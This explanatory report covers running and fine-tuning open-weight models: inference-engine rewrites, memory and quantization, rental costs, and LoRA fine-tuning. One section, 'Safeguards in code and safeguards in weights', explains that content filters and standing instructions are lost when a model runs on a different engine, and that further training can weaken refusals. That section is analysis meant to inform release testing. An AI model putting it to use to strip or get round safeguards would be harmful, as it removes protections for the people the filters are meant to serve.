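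ServerBench checked that each engine processed the whole input, gave consistent output and stopped correctly, among other things. It also compared the engine's answers to 20 questions with those of a plain implementation, and allowed at most two fewer correct answers. This comparison would catch a badly broken engine but not a slightly inaccurate one. Transformers already contained the mathematics of each model, so the agents mainly had to make a correct calculation faster while keeping it correct.

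In a personal blog post, *Zero to Inference Engine in Two Days* (2026), a front-end engineer with no background in programming graphics chips reports that an AI-written engine reached 91.5 percent of SGLang's speed. This figure measures only speed, and an engine can be that fast while computing the wrong results.

Seger and colleagues were right that language models can write inference code, at least when the architecture is documented and there is a reference to test against. Their claim that models can do this easily is more doubtful, because the fastest results came from people who knew what to ask for or from systems with elaborate checks.

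### Where rewrites go wrong

For example, a new engine may run Inkling's unusual layers incorrectly. The attention formula above ignores the order of the tokens. Most models supply the order by rotating the queries and keys through angles that depend on each token's position. Inkling instead calculates a fourth list for each token, in addition to the query, key and value, and combines it with the distance between two tokens to adjust their attention score. Its short convolutions also mix each token's list with those of the few tokens just before it. An engine built for a standard model has no code for either operation. If it left them out, it would still produce text, but every later layer would receive input unlike anything in training.

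A convolution also requires the engine to store the lists for the last few tokens as well as their keys and values. Kamahori and colleagues had a similar problem with Olmo-Hybrid-7B, a model in which some layers keep a running summary of the text instead of separate keys and values for each token. Their agents failed the accuracy checks for six rounds while building storage that could handle both kinds of layer.

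Phones show how much work a new design can cause. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EngineAgent*, recorded how soon four engines for phones and similar devices could run three new models:

| Model | Release | llama.cpp | MNN | MLC-LLM | ExecuTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 March 2026 | same day | same day | 6 days | 30 days |
| Gemma4-E2B | 2 April 2026 | same day | 7 days | unsupported | unsupported |
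| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 11 May 2026 | same day | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |

Even when an engine supported a model, the support was often partial. llama.cpp at first ran all three models only on the main processor, and ExecuTorch ran Qwen3.5-2B only for text. Adding that model to MNN, Alibaba's engine, meant changing 42 files and more than 4,200 lines, partly because different phone chips need different code. Huang and colleagues then built an agent system to do this work and tested it on 12 combinations of model, engine and chip. To succeed, the program had to run on a real device and produce the same scores as a reference. The system succeeded on 75 percent of the combinations, compared with 33.3 percent for the best ordinary coding agent. Ordinary agents often failed because they changed one part of an engine and missed others that depended on it.

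Using the wrong chat template can cause errors even when all the arithmetic is right, because the model receives the wrong input. If the input lacks the markers the model learned in post-training, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, or fail to stop. Inkling's launch command for vLLM therefore selects a tokenizer mode written for this model. It also selects code that separates Inkling's reasoning from its answer, and code that recognises its calls to other programs.

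The hardest case would be a weight file whose developer had published no code and no description. Someone rewriting the engine could learn a lot from the names and shapes of the blocks, but not which non-linear function to apply or exactly how to combine two results. They could still try the likely options on ordinary text and see which gave the right next tokens the highest probabilities. This might well work for a design close to existing models, but a new kind of layer would be much harder. Without a reference to compare against, nobody could be sure that the last small error was gone. Developers who want people to use their models have little reason to create this problem.

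### Speed is harder than correctness

A simple engine can process one request at a time and recalculate everything it needs, while a fast one serves many users at once, reuses work from earlier requests, keeps the chip busy and decides which request to handle next. vLLM's developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, about 64 a day, according to *InfraDev* (2026). Many of those changes wouldn't matter to someone running one model on one machine, but they give an idea of how much work goes into a fast general engine.

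Agents have become better at this work. In *InferenceBench* (July 2026), the best agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and achieved an overall speedup of 8.08 over the starting point. vLLM with its default settings reached 4.05, but SMAC, a conventional program that searches for good settings, reached 11.53. By November, 13 of the 33 servers in ServerBench beat the better of vLLM and SGLang on value per dollar of chip time, counting only requests answered quickly enough. The best result was 4.87 times the vLLM figure. Each server had to handle only one model, one set of chips and one type of work, so these servers are not general replacements for vLLM.

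Optimization also introduces new failures. One agent in ServerBench changed its rules for admitting requests and tested the new rules only on short prompts. In the final test, its server stalled on a 315,000-token input because the rules left some long requests waiting forever. Another agent's server crashed when it stored the same opening text a second time, which the agent had not tested. Zhong and colleagues found recorded checks of natural stopping, under load or with long inputs, for only five of the 33 submitted servers.

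For access to a model, correctness matters more than speed. A slow but correct engine is enough for one patient person, but a company serving thousands of customers needs a fast one to keep its costs down.

### Safeguards in code and safeguards in weights

Running a model on a different engine can remove a safeguard, depending on where the developer put it. Seger and colleagues explain that developers add content filters as extra steps in the inference code, without changing the behaviour of the model itself. A different engine does not include those steps unless its author writes them. Someone who runs a released model on llama.cpp for privacy or to save money therefore runs it without the developer's filter, even if they did not intend to avoid it.

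| Safeguard | Where it is | Does it work in another engine? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in post-training | Weights | Yes |
| Gaps in knowledge from filtered training data | Weights | Yes |
| Filter on requests or answers | Code around the model | Only if someone adds it |
| Standing instructions to the model | Text added to each request | Only if someone adds it |
| Hidden marking of AI text through the choice of tokens | Token-picking step | Only if someone adds it |
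| Usage records and account bans | Operator's service | No |

A model refuses a request when its weights give high probabilities to the tokens of a refusal, and a correctly rewritten engine reproduces those probabilities like any others. If the engine matches the developer's probabilities on harmful requests, the model will refuse about as often as the original does without its filters. Whoever runs the model can also add their own filters, as a company offering it to the public may want to do.

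A test of a hosted chatbot measures the model together with the software around it, such as a filter on its answers. If the filter blocks most of the harmful answers, the test can make the weights look safer than they are. Before releasing the weights, the developer needs to test the model with the filter switched off, since many users will run it that way. Even then, the results apply only to the weights as released, because further training can weaken the model's refusals.

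## The hardware needed to run a released model

A machine can run a model only if it has enough memory for the weights. Inkling's files are free, but the 16-bit version is too large to fit on any single chip and takes almost two days to download over a 100-megabit connection.

### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed to run a model is roughly

memory ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory.

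A byte is eight bits, so a 16-bit weight takes two bytes. Inkling's 975 billion weights take up 1,950 gigabytes at that size. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, they take up about 488 gigabytes.

Working memory mostly holds the keys and values of earlier tokens. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it typically adds about 20 percent, but the amount grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, the paper gives 810 gigabytes for the 16-bit weights and 123 gigabytes for the keys and values of a 128,000-token text, or about a megabyte per token. Conversations can share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own keys and values. Inkling needs less working memory than its size suggests, because only 11 of its 66 layers have to keep keys and values for the whole text.

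Graphics chips have their own fast memory, but not much of it. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes and the newer B300 has 288. An engine therefore splits a large model across several chips, which exchange intermediate results at every layer. Hugging Face recommends these configurations:

| Version | Memory | Number of H200s | Number of B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling, 16-bit | 2,000 GB | 16 | 8 |
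| Inkling, 4-bit | 600 GB | 8 | 4 |
| Inkling-Small, 16-bit | 600 GB | 8 | 4 |
| Inkling-Small, 4-bit | 180 GB | 2 | 1 |

A typical server holds eight of these chips, so the 16-bit version of Inkling needs two H200 servers with a fast connection between them. That leaves only about 300 gigabytes for working memory. The 4-bit version fits in one server with more than 500 gigabytes free. Fine-tuning all of the model's weights takes several times as much memory as running it.

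### Quantization

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. Suppose a block of weights contains 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and −0.04. Four bits can represent 16 different values, enough for the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The program divides the largest weight by 7 to get a scale of 0.1 and stores each weight as the nearest whole multiple of that scale. Two bits can represent only four values, enough for −1, 0 and 1, so the scale becomes 0.7.

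| Original weight | Stored at 4 bits | Value in use | Stored at 2 bits | Value in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| −0.33 | −3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every input is 1, the products add up to 0.45 with the original weights, 0.5 with the 4-bit weights and 0.7 with the 2-bit weights. Real models add up thousands of products at a time, and many of the rounding errors cancel out. But rounding to very few bits still loses too much information.

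The file also has to contain the scales. In NVFP4, the Nvidia format that Thinking Machines Lab used for its own 4-bit version, every 16 weights share an 8-bit scale, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per weight and the total for Inkling to about 550 gigabytes. Blocks kept at higher precision probably account for most of the remaining difference from Hugging Face's figure of 600 gigabytes. A B300 can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, but the older H200 has to convert the weights back to 16 bits first, so quantization saves memory on the H200 without reducing the arithmetic.

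Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized versions of open-weight models, measured the loss from quantization for Inkling in *Inkling - How to Run Locally* (2026). It checked how often the quantized model's most probable next token matched the original's.

| Version | Memory | Same first choice as at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 bits mixed | 870 GB | 99.8% |
| 4-bit | 600 GB | 94.4% |
| 3-bit | 450 GB | 88.7% |
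| 2-bit | 325 GB | 81.0% |
| 1-bit | 290 GB | 74.2–77.4% |

These percentages measure agreement with the original model's choices, not correctness. Choosing "large" where the original would choose "big" counts as a disagreement, and so does choosing the wrong digit in a sum. Unsloth argues that the 1-bit version mostly makes different but valid choices and will always answer 4 to "What is 2+2?". That may be right for easy questions, but the measurement can't establish it for hard ones. One wrong token, such as the faulty quotation marks that Woods's laptop engine produced with 2-bit experts, can break a program. Results on actual tasks are more informative. Unsloth reported in September 2025 that its 3-bit version of another large model, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 75.6 percent on a programming test, ahead of many models at full precision, but this is one test of one model, reported by the company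 that quantized it.

Unsloth's documentation lists the 1-bit version of Inkling at 270 gigabytes and the 16-bit original at 1,900, a reduction of 86 percent. Hugging Face's guide gives that figure but also gives 95 percent, which is impossible because even exactly one bit per weight would save only 93.75 percent. The "1-bit" file averages 2.2 bits per weight because Unsloth keeps the blocks that suffer most from rounding at higher precision. Another publisher's text-only 1-bit version, described in *Inkling GGUF*, takes 226 gigabytes, which is also far more than a 95 percent reduction would allow.

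The "1-bit" label is even less informative for other models. Unsloth's 1-bit version of Inkling 2 Small, which came out on 12 November 2026, is only 56 percent smaller than the original and has the same first choice of next token as the original 90 percent of the time.

### Why a mixture of experts can run from ordinary memory

To generate a token for one user, the machine has to read every active weight from memory once. This usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the speed limit is roughly

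tokens per second ≤ memory speed / size of the active weights.

At 4 bits per parameter, Inkling's 41 billion active parameters take up about 20.5 gigabytes, not counting the quantization scales. If all 975 billion parameters were active, as in a conventional model, the hardware would have to read 488 gigabytes for each token. The table shows the effect of this difference at typical memory speeds.

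| Where the weights are | Speed | Limit for Inkling | Limit for a conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of one H200 | 4,800 GB/s | 234 tokens/s | 10 tokens/s |
| Ordinary memory of a large server | 500 GB/s | 24 tokens/s | 1 token/s |
| Fast solid-state drive | 10 GB/s | 0.5 tokens/s | 0.02 tokens/s |

The first row is hypothetical because one H200 can't hold either model. Several chips reading in parallel would be faster. The second row matters more for cost, because ordinary memory is far cheaper per gigabyte than the memory on a graphics chip. A mixture of experts can run from ordinary memory at about the speed a person reads, while a conventional model of the same size would be too slow for most purposes. All the experts still have to be stored where the machine can reach them quickly.

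The same trade-off exists among small models. jhammant's *The LLM Time Machine* notes that in April 2026 the conventional model Qwen 3.6 27B beat every comparable mixture of experts on benchmarks, including one with 80 billion parameters, but generated text more slowly than any of them. Qwen 3.6 27B uses all 27 billion parameters for each token, while the others use about 3 billion.

llama.cpp can divide a model between the two kinds of memory, with as many layers as possible on the graphics chip and the rest in ordinary memory. Unsloth's advice is that the two together should comfortably exceed the size of the file. At 1 bit, Inkling therefore needs a machine with about 290 gigabytes in total, such as a high-end Mac Studio, and it can run without any graphics chip. Unsloth's *Run Kimi 2.6 Guide!* reports more than 40 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, on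 machines with 350 gigabytes of combined memory. The speed on a particular machine depends heavily on how much of that memory belongs to graphics chips.

Long inputs are slow to process on machines without graphics chips. The engine can process many input tokens together, so it reads each weight less often and arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Inkling needs at least 8.2 × 10^15 FLOP to process a 100,000-token document. An H100 would take about 20 seconds at the rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. An ordinary processor running at 2 × 10^12 operations per second would take more than an hour before it began to answer.

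### Buying, renting and hosted inference

Someone who wants to use Inkling can buy a machine, rent one, or pay a company that already runs the model. In August 2026, IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, cited prices of $30,000 to $55,000 for a single H200 and $320,000 to $420,000 for a server with eight. One of these servers can run the 4-bit version of Inkling. The 16-bit version would need two, which would cost $640,000 to $840,000, not including networking.

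Renting requires much less money up front. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), gives median advertised prices for November 2026 of $4.61 an hour for an H200 and $9.32 for a B300. With Hugging Face's configurations, this comes to:

| Version | Rented H200s, per hour | Rented B300s, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling, 16-bit | $73.76 | $74.56 |
| Inkling, 4-bit | $36.88 | $37.28 |
| Inkling-Small, 16-bit | $36.88 | $37.28 |
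| Inkling-Small, 4-bit | $9.22 | $9.32 |

Renting eight H200s to run 4-bit Inkling costs about $150 for four hours, or about $27,000 for a month of continuous use. After 12 to 16 months of continuous use, the rent adds up to the price of the server, not counting what an owner would spend on electricity and maintenance. At 40 hours a week, that would take more than four years.

Prices vary widely around the medians. In Sarı's data, an H200 costs $2.09 an hour from the cheapest provider and $13.78 from Microsoft. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) puts Amazon's price for reserved B300s at $14.04 an hour from July, after the second increase that year. Only 10 percent of B300 listings and 30 percent of H100 listings were marked as available in early November, though many of the others gave no stock status. Some providers also rent out only large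 units, such as the 36 chips for $381 an hour listed in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*.

Several companies sell hosted inference for Inkling through an API. NeuronFeed lists Together, Fireworks, Modal, Databricks and Baseten. These services usually charge by the token. Hugging Face also rents out a ready-made installation of 4-bit Inkling-Small for $22 an hour, with no charge while it is switched off. It runs on eight RTX PRO 6000 cards and generates about 140 tokens per second for a single user. A user who kept it busy alone would pay

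$22 / (140 × 3,600) × 1,000,000 ≈ $44 per million tokens.

Serving one user at a time is expensive because the machine reads the weights from memory for that user alone. With many users, it can read a block of weights once and apply it to all their tokens. If the same installation produced a total of 2,500 tokens per second for 50 users, the cost would fall to $2.44 per million tokens. A large host can keep its machines full this way, but a small company with its own server often can't.

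Token prices have also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, partly because of better hardware and more efficient models. Chip rents have risen in 2026, but a customer who needs a fixed level of performance can often move to a smaller model. Inkling-Small, for example, scored 40 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, against 41 for Inkling, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*. At 4 bits, renting chips to run Inkling-Small costs a quarter as much as for Inkling.

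### How long until a comparable model fits on one consumer card

A model the size of Inkling will not fit on a gaming card, but smaller models keep improving. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card then selling for under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. This is still its latest estimate of that lag.

OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, in December 2024. The open-weight EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 percent about seven months later, in July 2025. At 4 bits each, its 32 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes, about half the memory of a 32-gigabyte graphics card.

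Epoch AI warns that the practical lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. Small models also tend to know fewer facts, as Inkling-Small's results on SimpleQA showed, and a science test doesn't measure this well. The estimate is more than a year old, and newer evidence suggests that progress on fixed hardware has continued. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compared the best open-weight models that a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory could run. The top score on the Artificial Analysis index was 10 in May 2024 and 4.7 times as high two years later, though this doesn't mean the models became 4.7 times as intelligent. One of the models from May 2026, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 46 and is small enough to run on a gaming card. The comparison leaves out closed models, so it can't be used to update the estimate of the lag.

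### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

For people with better hardware, the relevant comparison is between closed models and open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as widening slightly, from around three months in October 2025.

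The lag appears longer in some areas. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months for cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The lag also varies by test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test or accidentally train it on the questions, so the private figure is probably closer to what users experience.

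All of these lags measure the age of the closed model that an open one has matched, so they are a poor guide to how far open models trail the newest closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a level that a closed model had first reached 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

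A model that lags by a few months can still be good enough for serious work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that GLM 5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. They thought nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, despite the attention it received.

The strongest open-weight models are also the hardest to run. According to Tunguz, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as Inkling. Its weights need at least 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, more than a server with eight H200s can hold in GPU memory. The shorter lags therefore apply to people who can use data-centre hardware, while the lag of 6 to 12 months applies to people with one gaming card.

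### Release and practical access

Solaiman and colleagues argue that debates about openness focus too much on whether a developer releases a model and too little on whether people can use it. They divide access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces and skill), and utility (such as which languages a model handles well). A university laboratory may not have enough chips to run a released model. Almost anyone can find a closed model easy to use if it has a good chat interface, including people with harmful aims and few computer skills.

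One comparison covered two open-weight and two closed models from the point of view of a user in early 2025. Running Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits took 12 H100s, which cost at least $300,000. DeepSeek's V3 took eight H200s, which cost $256,000. The closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were more accessible by this measure because their developers ran them and the user needed no hardware.

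People can use open-weight models without buying hardware. Solaiman and colleagues note that renting is often more accessible than buying, and their price comparison supports this. A million output tokens cost $1.10 from DeepSeek's API for V3, $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $30 for GPT-4. Quantization also reduces the hardware needed. Unsloth's *Inkling GGUF* page recorded 460,439 downloads of its quantized files in a month. Many of these may be repeated or automatic, but the number suggests interest well beyond the few organisations that could run the 16-bit version.

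The reply is convincing for occasional use. At $37 an hour, renting hardware is a minor obstacle for a researcher who needs a model for a day, and far less of one than the tens of millions of dollars needed for pretraining. The reply is weaker for a university or small company that needs a model all year, or for anyone who can't find available chips when they need them. The argument that large models limit misuse to well-resourced actors also rests on cost, so it seems less persuasive at rental prices than at purchase prices.

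Renting a machine also gives users more access to a model than using a hosted copy. Renters need an account with the provider, but they load the weights themselves and can use and change them almost as freely as on their own machine. Users of a hosted model have the same limits as any API customer.

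## How fine-tuning works and what it costs

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by the same procedure as pretraining, but on far less data, so it takes little computation. For a model as large as Inkling, memory is the bigger obstacle, because the standard procedure stores several extra numbers for every weight it changes. Newer methods leave the original weights unchanged and avoid most of this extra memory use, so someone who can run a large model can usually fine-tune it with only slightly more hardware.

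### One training step

Suppose the law firm from the earlier example wants Inkling to draft contracts in the firm's style. It collects instructions and pairs each with a document the firm wrote in response. The training program puts a pair into the chat template, runs a forward pass, and compares the model's probabilities with the tokens the firm's lawyers wrote. The program usually counts the error only on the document, since the firm doesn't need a model that writes instructions.

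Suppose the firm always writes "shall" where the model usually writes "will". This example covers only those two tokens and the model's last layer. The model gives "shall" a probability of 0.2 and "will" a probability of 0.8, so the error is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The error signal for the score of "shall", the right token, is its probability minus 1, or −0.8. For "will", it is the probability itself, 0.8.

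Each weight in the last layer multiplies an input and adds the product to a score. The weight's gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes, equals the input times the error signal. With an input of 0.5, a weight that feeds the score for "shall" has a gradient of −0.4. The program multiplies each gradient by a setting called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. At a learning rate of 0.1, this weight rises by 0.04. If ten such weights feed each score, the score for "shall" rises by 0.2, the score for "will" falls by 0.2, and the probability of "shall" goes from 0.20 to 0.27.

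A real step does this for all the layers at once and averages the gradients over a batch of examples. One pass through the training set is called an epoch, and most fine-tuning jobs run for a few epochs. The model uses the same weights for sentences that the firm never supplied, so it becomes more likely to write "shall" in those too. This makes fine-tuning useful, but it is also how training on one task can damage the model's performance on another.

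### Why full fine-tuning needs so much memory

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Adam, the most common algorithm for turning gradients into changes, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its past gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with consistently small gradients still move at a useful speed. Rajbhandari and colleagues, who designed the ZeRO training system, gave the usual account of the memory this takes in 2020:

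| Stored for each weight | Bytes | Total for Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Weight used in the calculation, 16-bit | 2 | 1.95 TB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 1.95 TB |
| More precise copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 | 3.9 TB |
| Running average of gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 3.9 TB |
| Running average of squared gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 3.9 TB |
| Total | 16 | 15.6 TB |

Training keeps the 32-bit copy because small updates can be lost to rounding in the BF16 format. Just above 0.5, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.004 apart. If a training step added 0.0001 to a weight of 0.5, the result would round back to 0.5, and the weight would still be 0.5 after a thousand such steps.

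A mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce the memory needed here. Only 41 billion of Inkling's weights are active for any one token, but nearly all of the experts receive some tokens over a whole batch, so the program has to store gradients and averages for all 975 billion. The 15.6 terabytes needed would fill 111 H200s, at 141 gigabytes each, compared with the 16 that Hugging Face recommends for running the model. Fourteen servers of eight chips would cost about $516 an hour at the median price for November 2026, if that many connected servers were available to rent. The program needs more memory to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. The total also depends on the optimizer. Thinking Machines Lab trained most of Inkling's weights with Muon, which keeps one running average instead of two and would reduce the 15.6 terabytes to about 11.7,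 or 12 bytes per weight.

### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by freezing the original weights. Hu and colleagues introduced it in 2021. A layer's weights form a matrix W, a grid of numbers, and LoRA replaces it with

W' = W + (α/r) × BA,

where B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide matrix with r rows, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The number r is the rank. Only B and A change in training. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 × 16 entries and A has 16 × 4,096, which makes 131,072 in all, or 0.8 percent of the original.

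The saving comes at the price of some freedom. Take a rank of 1, with the column (1, 2, 0) for B and the row (3, 0, 1) for A. Their product is a grid of nine numbers:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The six stored numbers produce a matrix of nine, but every row is a multiple of (3, 0, 1). A higher rank adds more such patterns together and can represent more complicated changes. LoRA works if a few patterns are enough to build the change that fine-tuning has to make, even though the weights themselves are too complicated to build that way.

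Before training, the program fills A with random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, so the model starts out exactly as its developer released it. After training, the user can add BA to W once and save the result as an ordinary weight file, and the model runs at its original speed. They can also keep A and B in a separate small file, called an adapter.

Based on the table above, full fine-tuning of the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 268 megabytes, at 16 bytes per weight. With LoRA, the frozen weights take 2 bytes each and the 131,072 new numbers take 16 bytes each, for a total of about 36 megabytes. On OpenAI's GPT-3, a conventional model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to reduce training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Each adapted version took 35 megabytes of storage instead of 350 gigabytes.

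Most of the remaining memory holds the frozen weights, which can be quantized. Dettmers and colleagues did this in 2023 with QLoRA, which stores the frozen weights at 4 bits, converts each block back to 16 bits when a calculation needs it, and trains a 16-bit adapter on top. The rounding errors in the frozen weights don't change, so the adapter can learn to compensate for some of them. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on one 48-gigabyte chip, and reported that ordinary fine-tuning would take more than 780 gigabytes. That is 12 bytes per weight, so it evidently leaves out the 32-bit copy. For Inkling, the same approach would reduce the frozen weights from two terabytes to about 600 gigabytes. That fits in one server of eight H200s, with roughly 500 gigabytes left for the adapter and the intermediate results.

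### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. Models trained with LoRA generally learned less, especially when trained on billions of tokens, but they kept more of their other abilities.

The most careful comparison since then is *LoRA Without Regret*, published by John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, one of instructions and one of reasoning, with ranks from 1 to 512. They tried a range of learning rates for each rank, which matters because LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and using one rate for both would put one of them at a disadvantage. They measured the error in predicting the next token instead of scores on particular tasks.

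With high ranks, LoRA's error fell along almost the same curve as that of full fine-tuning. With low ranks it eventually fell behind, and it did so sooner the lower the rank. Schulman and his colleagues attribute this to the adapter's limited capacity. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits of information per parameter, and a typical text dataset contains at most about 1 bit per token that the model could not already predict. On Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-256 adapter for all layers has 700 million parameters. A rank-32 adapter would have an eighth of that, 88 million, which by this rule is enough for about 175 million tokens. The law firm's documents are unlikely to contain that many. The rule can underestimate how much data an adapter can handle, since a model can learn from its training data without memorising it. It can also overestimate it, since a network reaches 2 bits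 per parameter only after very long training.

Hu and colleagues recommended applying LoRA only to the attention matrices, and much later work did the same. Thinking Machines Lab found that this was clearly worse than adapting the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, even with the same number of trained parameters. LoRA's performance also dropped more than full fine-tuning's when batches were large, and a higher rank did not help. Both methods did best with small batches, so this drop may not matter much in practice.

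Thinking Machines Lab has a commercial interest in these results, because the fine-tuning service it launched two days later offers only LoRA. Others have repeated parts of the work. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* used Qwen3-4B and 6,400 training examples, and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning when data was scarce but needed a learning rate about ten times as high. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of its training library, explains how to reproduce the results. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on a model of Inkling's size, where full fine-tuning would be expensive enough to discourage the attempt.

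### The compute for a fine-tuning job

LoRA also requires less computation than full fine-tuning. Ordinary training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter and token, and 2 of those go to calculating the gradient of every weight. LoRA needs these gradients only for A and B. For an N-by-N matrix and an adapter of rank r, Thinking Machines Lab counts 2N² + 6Nr multiplications for LoRA and 3N² for full fine-tuning. With N at 4,096 and r at 16, LoRA needs 67.4 percent as many multiplications, or slightly more than 4 FLOP per active parameter and token.

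If the law firm has 2,000 documents of 2,500 tokens and trains for two epochs, the model processes 10 million tokens. On Inkling this takes

4 × (41 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) ≈ 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP,

nearly seven million times less than the 1.1 × 10^25 estimated for pretraining. The estimate leaves out attention between tokens, which adds more for long documents. Many training programs also save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again in the backward pass, which would raise the 4 to about 6. Neither correction changes the comparison much.

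At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the useful speed assumed for pretraining, one H100 would take 68 minutes to do the arithmetic, which would cost about $3 at October's transaction price. But Inkling doesn't fit on one H100. To train on the 16-bit weights, the firm would have to rent at least 16 H200s, for about $74 an hour in total, and these would finish the arithmetic in under five minutes. Most of the bill would be for the time the chips wait while the firm loads two terabytes of weights, looks at the results and fixes mistakes.

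### Tinker

A service can avoid most of this waste by letting many customers share the same chips. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, which opened in October 2025, keeps one copy of each base model in memory and trains a separate adapter for each customer. The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the alternative as hiring an infrastructure team, finding chips, setting up software and debugging failed runs. The company is selling the service, but a model that needs several servers does require this work.

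The customer's program runs on an ordinary computer and calls four functions. *forward_backward* sends a batch of examples and calculates the gradients, *optim_step* changes the adapter, *sample* generates text, and *save_state* stores the result. Together they make up the training step described above, and the customer controls the data, the measure of error and the order of operations. Switching to a different model requires changing one line of text, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). Tinker started with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. In December 2025 it ended its waiting list and added Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*.

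Tinker charges by the token. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) listed the prices that took effect on 17 July 2026, and the Chinese news report *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (智东西, 2026) gave the price for Inkling 2 Small in November.

| Model | Active parameters | Training price per million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | $0.44 | $4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3 billion | $1.18 | $12 |
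| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | $4.10 | $41 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 32 billion | $4.84 | $48 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17 billion | $6.60 | $66 |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 17 billion | $1.50 | $15 |

Thinking Machines Lab tells customers in its *Model Lineup* that the cost of a mixture of experts is proportional to its active parameters, but the prices in the table fit this only loosely. Qwen3.5-397B and Inkling 2 Small both have 17 billion active parameters, yet training the first cost more than four times as much. Some of the difference may come from price cuts the company mentioned in October, and some may come from its wish to promote its own model.

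LLM Reference, a directory of models and prices, listed the first Inkling at $4.68 per million output tokens on Tinker. Training prices for the larger mixture-of-experts models have been 0.9 to 1.5 times the output price, which would put Inkling's at $4 to $7. Forkast gave a training price of $1.73 in an article about Inkling-Small, and scaling this up by active parameters yields $5.91, which is within that range. The law firm's 10 million tokens would then cost between $41 and $70, or up to $140 if the listed price already included the half-price launch offer.

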